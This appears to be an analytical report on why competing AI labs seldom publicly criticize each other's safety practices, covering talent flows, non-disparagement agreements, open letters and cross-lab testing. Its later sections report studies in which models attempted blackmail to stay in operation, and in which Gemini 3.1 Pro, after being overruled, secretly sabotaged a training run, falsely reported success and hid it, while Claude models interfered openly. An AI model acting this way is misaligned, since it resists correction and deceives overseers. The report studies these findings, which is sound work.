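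All of these studies measure the damage done by the failure itself, but Alder needs to know how much its own criticism would add. If Alder reveals something new, it may cause all of the damage. But the Hugging Face break-in had already been widely reported when OpenAI admitted it, so a remark from Google would hardly have made the public more afraid of AI. Fear for the industry's reputation therefore explains rivals' silence that July rather poorly, and fear of questions about their own models explains it better.

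### When a denial backfires

Alder could tell people that it doesn't do what Birch did, without attacking Birch. *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on when this works and on how a scandal at one brand changes people's beliefs about competing brands and about the type of product. A scandal spreads more easily if people associate the two brands closely and think the problem is relevant to that type of product.

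In one test, Roehm and Tybout examined how a pollution scandal at Nike affected Reebok, according to Arway's master's thesis, *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (2019). Participants who had first thought about how the two brands differ considered Reebok less likely to be involved in such a scandal. Roehm and Tybout concluded that a denial helps if people already suspect the competitor but will "boomerang" if they don't. A customer who had never connected Reebok with the scandal may wonder why the company is denying it.

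Borah and Tellis found that when carmakers advertised apologies for their recalls, the advertisements drew attention to the problem and harmed both the company that apologized and its rivals. Borah advised innocent competitors to keep quiet and wait, then make themselves look more different from their rivals before the next recall.

Staying silent can also be risky. In 2009 the supplier Peanut Corporation of America caused a deadly salmonella outbreak. Jarred peanut butter was not contaminated, but its sales fell anyway. Arway reports that Peter Pan, which advertised the safety of its product, lost 45 percent of its sales, while Skippy said nothing and lost 54 percent. Peter Pan did slightly better despite its own salmonella outbreak two years earlier. This compares only two brands, so the difference may have had other causes.

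The timing advice is hard for AI labs to apply. If people judge all AIs by the behavior of one, suspicion spreads almost at once, and a lab should promptly say how it differs. But it has to be sure that it does differ, and Anthropic would have struggled to claim that in July 2026 because of its own break-ins.

### Labs with failings of their own

General Motors did the opposite of what Borah recommends. When Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2010, partly over accelerator pedals, GM offered special deals to attract worried Toyota owners. Some of the brands GM was advertising used the same pedal.

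The labs have plenty of lapses of their own that a rival could point to if they criticized it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, but did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, until about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Marks admitted such lapses when he criticized xAI three months later, which left xAI's defenders less to reveal.

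Weakened promises leave a lab even more open to countercriticism, because nearly every lab has some. The outside reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". If any of the four accused another of breaking its word, it would face the same accusation.

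OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to suggest that a rival's safeguards were inadequate, and most readers could guess which rival it meant.

The likelihood of retaliation is unclear. Responses to the 2025 and 2026 criticisms were fairly mild. When Barak and Marks criticized xAI, its adviser denied the charge but did not publish a list of OpenAI's failings. The probability of 0.5 used in the calculation may therefore be too high. But labs may criticize only when they have already judged retaliation unlikely, in which case the mild responses are weak evidence of what would happen if Google criticized OpenAI.

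### Rivals that invest in each other

Several of these companies also own stakes in each other or sell each other computing power. The table shows some of the main ties at the end of 2025.

| Company | Investment in a rival lab | Computing sold to a rival lab |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27 percent of OpenAI; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic, which committed to spending $30 billion |
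| Google | About 14 percent of Anthropic, on early 2025 figures | Anthropic, with access to up to a million of Google's chips; OpenAI |
| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic | Anthropic; OpenAI, under a $38 billion contract over seven years |

Later funding rounds and Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 will have changed the ownership figures, but contracts for computing last for years.

A lab that invests in a rival hurts its own investment when it hurts that rival. With a 14 percent stake in Anthropic, Google would lose 1.4 if Anthropic lost 10, which would lower Google's total in the calculation from −2 to −3.4. Google would also be criticizing a large customer. If Anthropic criticized Google, it would be criticizing a supplier whose chips it needs to train and run its models. A contract would prevent Google from cutting off the supply in response, but Anthropic will want more chips when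 the contract ends.

Financial ties might help explain why Google DeepMind is so discreet, but Microsoft's behaviour suggests the effect is weak. Microsoft had promised Anthropic billions and was selling it computing power when Nadella and Suleyman criticized Anthropic's practices. Either they were not worried about the investment, or they thought their remarks would not hurt Anthropic's business. Financial ties also can't explain Meta's silence about the Hugging Face break-in, since Meta owns no part of OpenAI.

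### The lab that sells itself as safe

A lab known for caution has a reason to point out that others are less careful. A bank choosing between two equally capable models may pay more for the one it trusts, but it can't judge by itself which is more trustworthy. Investors may care too. In September 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that Anthropic and OpenAI were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed money before going public.

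Both companies were making the same claim, though, so neither could easily use it against the other. In the July index, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. A difference that small is hard to advertise. The gap between these labs and xAI, which failed, is much larger and fits the outlier case in the calculation.

General warnings are also more comfortable for labs than specific ones, because a chief executive who warns that AI could endanger humanity sounds responsible without accusing anyone. Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from current safety problems, such as the use of AI in war.

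Some labs gain from the opposite contrast. When Altman compared Anthropic's handling of Mythos to selling bomb shelters, he was telling customers that the danger was exaggerated and that OpenAI would give them more. A remark like this doesn't make people more afraid of AI and may reassure them. If there were no industry loss, Alder's total for criticizing an ordinary rival would be 4 − 3 = +1 instead of −2.

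This would explain why executives are more willing to publicly call a named rival too cautious than to call it careless, a pattern that neither antitrust nor defamation law can explain. The explanation is incomplete, because Altman's remark also implied that Anthropic frightens people for money, which could make the public more cynical about every lab's warnings, including OpenAI's.

### The race to the top

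Anthropic's theory is that one lab can improve the others without accusing them. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the company has aimed since its founding to show that a lab can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". It is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each lab cuts its testing because the others do.

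The race is supposed to work through imitation. Alder publicly adopts a costly precaution, such as letting outsiders test its models before release. Customers, job applicants and journalists then ask Birch why it doesn't do the same, and Birch copies the precaution to avoid looking worse. Once several labs have adopted it, nobody can plausibly call it impractical, and a government can make it compulsory for the rest.

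If Alder has publicly called Birch reckless, Birch's leaders may defend their old practice, because copying Alder would look like admitting the charge. If Alder has only set an example, they can present the change as their own idea. Setting an example also avoids most of the losses in the calculation. Suppose Alder gains 2 in goodwill and loses 1 by carrying it out. The total of +1 is better than staying silent or attacking an ordinary rival, but worse than the +3 from attacking an outlier.

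The history of safety frameworks gives the theory some support. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such policies during those months, at summits in Britain and South Korea, so it is hard to tell how much of this was imitation.

Labs can also copy each other in weakening their safety commitments. If Alder drops a promise to pause, Birch no longer looks worse for dropping its own. The index's reviewers said that the weakened pause commitments had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. A race to the top needs someone to object when a leading lab backtracks, and a lab that has committed itself to leading by example without criticizing others is badly placed to do that.

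Imitation also works better for things outsiders can see. Birch can copy Alder's published framework and then test its models carelessly without customers knowing. A lab that doesn't care how it looks doesn't have to copy anything. The outside evaluators Amodei proposed in September would help with both problems if governments required every lab to admit them.

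## How does a shared pool of researchers affect what labs say?

Former employees often know the most about a lab's safety work, and many of them now work for its competitors. They know how hard the lab looks for dangerous abilities in its models and how its managers react to bad results. But they have reasons not to criticize the lab publicly, since they owe it confidentiality, still have friends there and may want to go back.

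### A small pool

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group between December 2020 and February 2021. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps how about 60 leading people moved between about 40 organizations, and more of the moves begin or end at OpenAI than anywhere else. OpenAI had recruited heavily from Google Brain, where Dario Amodei once worked. The founders of xAI and Mistral also included people from older labs.

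Some researchers return to a lab they left. Three members of Thinking Machines' founding group returned to OpenAI together in January 2026, after about 15 months away. Lilian Weng, another co-founder, followed in the summer, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Schulman, who asked OpenAI for a transcript after the Hugging Face break-in, had worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines within seven months.

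Data on less famous researchers come from companies that sell or use them. Zeki Data, a British data firm, used public sources to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found a similar pattern a year earlier. About eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI and DeepMind had more employees than Anthropic, which accounts for part of the imbalance.

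### A possible future employer

A researcher at Alder who calls Birch's testing careless may be giving up a future job at Birch, though she probably would not have taken it. According to SignalFire, 22 percent of the people DeepMind had hired over the previous two years had already left. If a quarter of those who leave go to Anthropic, as Zeki's figures suggest, about one in 18 recent recruits makes that move. This estimate is rough because the two firms studied different groups at different times.

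However, even a researcher who stays at Alder can use a job offer from Birch to ask for a raise. Axios reports that some researchers expect their expertise to lose value as AI automates more of their work, so they may not want to offend a lab that might make them an offer now. Competition for researchers can also make them more willing to speak out, since someone whom four labs want to hire can risk annoying one of them.

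The best testimony comes from Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who then led research at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In a 2024 comment on the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that many researchers and lab employees, including herself, had felt they could share honest criticism of labs only with a few people they trusted. One reason she gave was the labs' informal power. A lab can lose interest in joint research with a critic, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their colleagues. Barnes also thought that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

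She did not mention losing a future job at the lab, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 give only mixed support to the idea that this fear keeps researchers quiet. Barak's criticism of xAI fits, since he was on leave from Harvard and could return to a career outside the labs. But few people leave Anthropic, so its researchers should have the least to fear from offending a rival, yet they don't seem to be the most outspoken. An OpenAI researcher publicly questioned Anthropic's governance, while the nearest an Anthropic researcher came to criticizing OpenAI was Marks's aside that it had "issues" too. With so few cases, this could easily be chance.

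### The people a lab wants to hire

A lab that insults a rival's employees is insulting people it may want to recruit. In his leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's staff "sort of a gullible bunch," though many of Anthropic's engineers had come from OpenAI. He soon apologized for the tone. Recruitment may have been one reason, though he had several others.

Criticizing a rival's managers may help a lab recruit that rival's researchers. An engineer who already worries about safety at her own lab may be pleased to hear a competitor agree. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that the company's safety culture had not kept pace with its products. He then joined Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan find that people who left OpenAI with a strong interest in safety mostly went to Anthropic or to new companies. So competition for staff gives Anthropic a reason to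 criticize OpenAI's leadership while staying polite about its researchers.

Criticism of a lab's safety work is hard to separate in practice from criticism of the researchers who ran the tests and wrote the system card. If one lab says that a rival's biological testing was careless, the few people who did that testing will know the criticism is about them. They may have studied with the first lab's head of testing or written papers with her.

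Joint work between labs makes public criticism more awkward. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe trying to get several labs to promise not to build models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor. A researcher who needs a rival lab to sign such a promise will hesitate to criticize that lab in public. If the lab signs, her silence may even do more for safety than her criticism would have.

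### What former employees may not say

Anyone who leaves a lab still has to keep its secrets. Suppose an engineer who knows that Birch ended a test early moves to Alder. She can't publish this, and Alder would take a serious legal risk by publishing what she told it. Even if Alder finds the same problem in Birch's public documents, it may stay silent to protect her from suspicion of leaking it. Companies do sue over secrets they believe former employees took to a competitor. Apple, for example, is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios.

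In a non-disparagement agreement, a person or company promises not to speak ill of another. This goes further than confidentiality because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's report that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars.

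Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the provision (Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). But the threat of losing shares could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never acted on it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Its list of possible signatories included people at Anthropic, an independent evaluator, and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. If these people did not criticize OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether they had no criticisms or had agreed not to voice them.

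On May 23 OpenAI announced that it would remove the nondisparagement clause from its exit papers and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. A provision is mutual if OpenAI also promised not to disparage the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they could include some of the founders of rival labs, but OpenAI did not publish a list of who had them.

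The release was also confusing. One former employee received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the ban on mentioning the agreement. The former employee asked OpenAI for permission before telling anyone.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and was now removing them. He also said that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. His statement did not lift ordinary confidentiality obligations.

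Confidentiality probably matters more than these clauses did. Barnes, who had signed OpenAI's agreement, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never influenced her decisions, partly because she assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She cared more about being known as someone who keeps agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information. She listed confidentiality first among the forces that hold critics back.

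OpenAI reminded its staff of these rules in the autumn of 2026 by firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic, said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had been working with other companies on the monitoring promises.

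Korbak and colleagues say that they stayed within the norms of their jobs and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right. Either way, a researcher who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may avoid talking to people at other organizations, and so know less about what rivals do.

### Two letters that blame no lab

Researchers at competing labs make joint public statements, sometimes while their employers are feuding. Two open letters in 2026 each collected hundreds of signatures.

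The first, "We Will Not Be Divided", appeared in late February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use. Employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse the same demands, in effect asking them to support a competitor. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that xAI had joined the Pentagon's classified work earlier that week. That made xAI an obvious rival to criticize, but the letter's organizers directed their appeal to Google and OpenAI instead.

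The second was "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter to the US government about controlling the pace of AI development. The table compares each letter's signatures soon after it appeared. The July figures come from a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

| | We Will Not Be Divided | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | 533 |
| OpenAI | More than 50 | 330 |
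| Google | Almost 400 | 191 |
| Meta | – | 62 |
| Other companies | – | 18 |
| Total | More than 450 | 1,134 |
| Anonymous | About half | 24 percent |

The July signatories made up a small share of each company's workforce. One estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers and slightly later counts, put them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes this estimate and notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. The number of OpenAI signatories had risen to 394 by October, according to Korbak and colleagues.

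A larger share of signatories stayed anonymous when they were demanding something of their own bosses than when some of the bosses had also signed. This suggests that signatories worry more about their current employer than about a future one, though the letters also differed in subject and in how controversial they were.

The July letter did not blame any lab, although OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in only a week earlier. It said that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A letter like this needs signatures from several labs, and naming OpenAI would probably have put off many of the 330 people from OpenAI who signed. thezvi makes a similar point about the letter's mild description of the dangers, arguing that a blunter one would have attracted fewer important signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,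 a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling".

Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, found the agreement striking because the industry has "many bitter rivalries" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The shared pool of researchers helps explain how people at four competitors could agree on a text. But it leads much more readily to statements about a common danger than to statements about one company's failure to run a test.

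### Leaving in order to speak

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. About six weeks later he resigned, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

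Coxon knew both labs from the inside, which makes him an unusually well-placed critic. But in the remarks that Nolan and Huamani quote, he talks about attitudes and the race between the companies, without saying that a particular test was inadequate or that either lab released a particular model too early. Confidentiality may have kept him from being more specific, or he may have thought individual tests were beside the point.

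Two of his colleagues backed him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. So Anthropic employees could say alarming things about the company in public and keep their jobs, at least for that week. But the remarks Nolan reports support only Coxon's account of the danger, not his claim that the company was acting irresponsibly.

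Shaya Zarkesh, who had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left at about the same time as Coxon but had a different complaint. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), an open letter that drew press attention in early December, he argued that the company thinks too badly of its competitors. Anthropic justifies building ever more powerful models partly by saying that others can't be trusted to lead. If its staff came to trust OpenAI more, this justification would be weaker, so they have a reason to keep assuming the worst. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh thought this had affected him too, and called his earlier view of Altman "far too cynical".

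Zarkesh changed his mind after hundreds of conversations with people at other labs and elsewhere in the field. He says few people leave Anthropic, so few have the same experience. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, says he had once described the company's culture as a "hive mind". The low turnover complicates the idea that a shared pool of researchers makes labs friendly, because the pool may connect people who move between labs, but Anthropic mostly hires people and keeps them.

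He is also sceptical of Anthropic's plan to lead by example, writing that this is difficult "when you have alienated the people you are trying to influence". He wants Amodei and Altman to talk more. He praised OpenAI for publishing figures on how fast its models were improving, though he admitted that a slowdown based on those figures might suit OpenAI. His own trust could be misplaced, since Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI after working there for years, and three months of conversations may not be enough to show that they were wrong.

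If Zarkesh is right that Anthropic's staff think the worst of OpenAI, affection for OpenAI can't be the reason the company rarely criticizes it in public.

Researchers can sometimes speak out without leaving their lab, as Barak, Marks and Hubinger show. They seem more likely to have to leave if they condemn their own employer outright, though there are exceptions when they do so in private. *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic in November. These people described a split between researchers and executives rather than between the two labs. A researcher with only enough courage for one public post may care more about what her own managers are doing than about a rival lab.

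### Individuals more than companies

The shared pool probably restrains researchers more than it restrains their employers. Researchers are the ones who signed Birch's confidentiality agreement, need its help with a joint project and will meet its staff at the next conference. Executives have to consider recruitment, but Altman publicly mocked Anthropic while the two companies were competing for the same engineers. The pool also doesn't easily explain why executives object to a rival's caution more readily than to its carelessness, since either complaint could offend the rival's staff.

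A shared pool of researchers may indirectly affect what labs say. A lab's official statement about a rival would normally start with a researcher who noticed something wrong, and if she keeps it to herself, the lab's executives have nothing to publish.

Public career records could provide better evidence. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) identifies AI workers' moves from consecutive jobs at companies with different owners. Its data end in 2022, before xAI, Mistral or Thinking Machines existed. Someone could extend the method to 2026 and compare the moves with what researchers posted after each major incident. If personal ties matter, researchers should criticize a lab less when many of their former colleagues work there.

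A simple comparison between labs would be misleading, though, because labs that exchange many researchers also tend to work in similar ways and have similar faults to hide. Following the same people over time, to see whether they become more outspoken once they have a secure job outside the industry, would be more convincing. Another test is OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to release former employees from non-disparagement agreements. If the agreements were what silenced them, those released should have started criticizing OpenAI more, while former employees who had never signed should have carried on as before.

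## Do labs assess each other by less public routes?

A lab that distrusts a rival's safeguards can test the rival's models, warn the rival privately, or support a common body that inspects every lab. The shortage of public criticism would matter less if these routes exposed careless work or led the rival to correct it. So far outsiders have learned most from the tests, which show how released models behave but reveal little about how the companies work.

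### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It accessed the Claude models through a public API, a connection open to outside developers (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests.

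| Area | What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its original instructions when a user tries to override them | About as well as o3 or slightly better; both kept a hidden password secret every time |
| Jailbreaking | Whether tricks, such as asking how people did something harmful "in the past", get forbidden help out of a model | Somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini |
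| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts | Refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, and were often wrong when they did answer |
| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people in pursuit of some other goal | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

Anthropic looked for different faults. It used agents built on Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were "much more willing" to help simulated users make drugs, develop biological weapons and plan terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. All the models, from both companies,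 would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

These were official company publications that named a rival and described faults in its models. None of the prominent criticisms from 2025 and 2026 came in that form. Anthropic even found that OpenAI's models weren't cautious enough, a criticism executives almost never make in public about a named competitor. OpenAI's main objection, that Claude refused so often that it was less useful, was a milder version of what OpenAI's chief executive said about Anthropic the next year.

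The difference is that both companies had agreed to the exercise, and neither accused the other of carelessness. OpenAI responded that Anthropic's findings largely matched its own research priorities and that GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, was already much better. The exercise did not include GPT-5, so Anthropic's results could not confirm that it was better.

Both companies also gave readers reasons to doubt their results. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions, and an automatic grader scored the answers. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI published this conclusion along with the scores, which suggests it wasn't only trying to embarrass its rival. Anthropic relied heavily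 on Claude to summarize and score the conversations, which could have biased the results, and its test set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

The exercise left out most of the two companies' safety practices. It could not show whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 properly before releasing it, how well Anthropic protected its model weights, or what either company was doing with unreleased models. OpenAI also warned that the tests were deliberately difficult and that the results were not an estimate of how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Outsiders could learn a good deal about six models, and they could check some of the findings because Anthropic released its test materials.

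OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said at the time that this kind of collaboration was becoming more important, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But no second exchange on the same terms is publicly known, either between these two companies or with Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, although both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the evaluation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The title of The Information's September 2026 article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, implies that the two companies had not signed a deal.

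### Testing a rival without its agreement

A lab can test a rival's model without an agreement if the model is already on sale. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese developers, as well as Anthropic's own. The study appeared on an Anthropic research blog. Lynch did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, two of the other researchers work at Anthropic, and another works at the UK AI Security Institute.

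In one scenario, an AI agent runs experiments for a fictional research project. The team wants to train away some of a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent has objected, and the project's leader has overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the training would appear to work but change nothing. It then reported success and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

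Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Of the other eleven models, only Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and it did so once. Several Claude models also interfered without permission but told the team, including Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these figures, though they look damaging for Google. The team developed the scenario by testing versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so a different scenario might have exposed problems in a different model. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it might act differently in real work.

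Besides discussing Google's model, the post remarks once on the company's practices, noting that Google has published no specification of Gemini's intended behavior comparable to Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. This resembles the complaint about xAI's missing system card, but it is a single dry sentence in a long technical post that few people outside the field will read. It comes close to an official company criticism of a named American rival, although the mixed authorship makes it hard to say whether Anthropic itself was speaking.

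Outsiders learn more from this kind of test than from most executives' remarks, because they can read the transcripts of all 240 runs and judge for themselves. The limit is the same as in 2025. No number of requests to Gemini would show whether Google found this behaviour before releasing the model and decided to accept it, or never looked for it.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members tell each other

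If a lab finds a dangerous flaw in a rival's model, a private warning may do more good than a public one, because it reaches the people who can fix the flaw without alerting criminals to it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about such flaws. xAI, the lab whose practices critics found easiest to fault, was not a member, so the agreement did not cover it.

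The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are unique to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) as examples of vulnerabilities. If Alder discovers a phrase that gets its own model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and suspects that the phrase works on Birch's model too, it can tell Birch the same day.

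A rival's poor conduct does not fit any of these categories. If Alder believes that Birch skipped its biological tests, Alder has no obvious way to say so under the agreement. Sharing is also voluntary, so Birch can keep a flaw to itself. As far as outsiders know, Birch also doesn't have to act on what the others tell it.

Very little of this becomes public. Felstead found "very few public details" about how the sharing worked. A year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that the system was running and handled information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Outsiders can learn from such statements that the labs have a way to warn each other, but they would not learn if, for example, one member had warned another about a weakness that was still there three months later.

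There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum describes a three-tier scheme, drawn up in March 2025, for deciding how widely to share the results of biological safety tests, with the general public as one of the audiences. Governments may learn more than the public, but also on the labs' terms. In a brief from May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing officials about new dangers, in exchanges "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share".

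In April 2026 the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation of their models by Chinese competitors (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). The Forum's director has said that antitrust law made the companies cautious even about this. Still, the arrangement shows that competitors can share sensitive information when an outsider is taking something from all of them. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would use the Forum to tell one another about careless testing.

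### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Some safety frameworks require a lab to judge a competitor's safeguards before it may use an exception. By October 2025, thirteen companies and institutes had published frameworks, and at least six of these allowed for comparison with competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization. The six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though some only hinted at such comparisons.

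The comparison depends on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from Birch's unprotected model, Alder's safeguards may no longer prevent much.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy covered the case in which another developer passes one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic then "might decide to lower" its own safeguards, because its contribution to the danger would be small. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Its first policy, from 2023, allowed such a step only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the authorities.

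OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set more conditions. Besides acknowledging the change publicly, the company would have to

- "rigorously confirm" that another developer had built or released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards
- conclude that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
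- share information to support its claim

Williams and colleagues doubt that a lab can know enough to make this judgement. Alder would first have to establish that Birch's model is dangerous, which developers struggle to do even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added stricter protections without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For Birch's model, Alder might have to rely on Birch's publications, which could be incomplete or exaggerate what the model can do.

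Alder would then have to show that Birch's safeguards are weaker. Birch may keep some of them secret, and Alder can't necessarily detect them by sending the model requests. Different training methods can also achieve the same protection. OpenAI and Anthropic's joint tests in 2025 could help, but the companies had switched off some safeguards for them, so the results understate the protection ordinary users get.

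Even if Alder got both judgements right, weakening its safeguards could still make the world more dangerous. A terrorist might never have heard of Birch's model, or might get further by using both models. Two companies selling chatbots that sometimes encourage suicide put more people at risk than one. And if each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one will escape is almost 2 percent. Alder also has a financial interest in a low opinion of Birch, because safeguards cost money and slow releases. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator that it needs fewer precautions because a competitor has killed more passengers.

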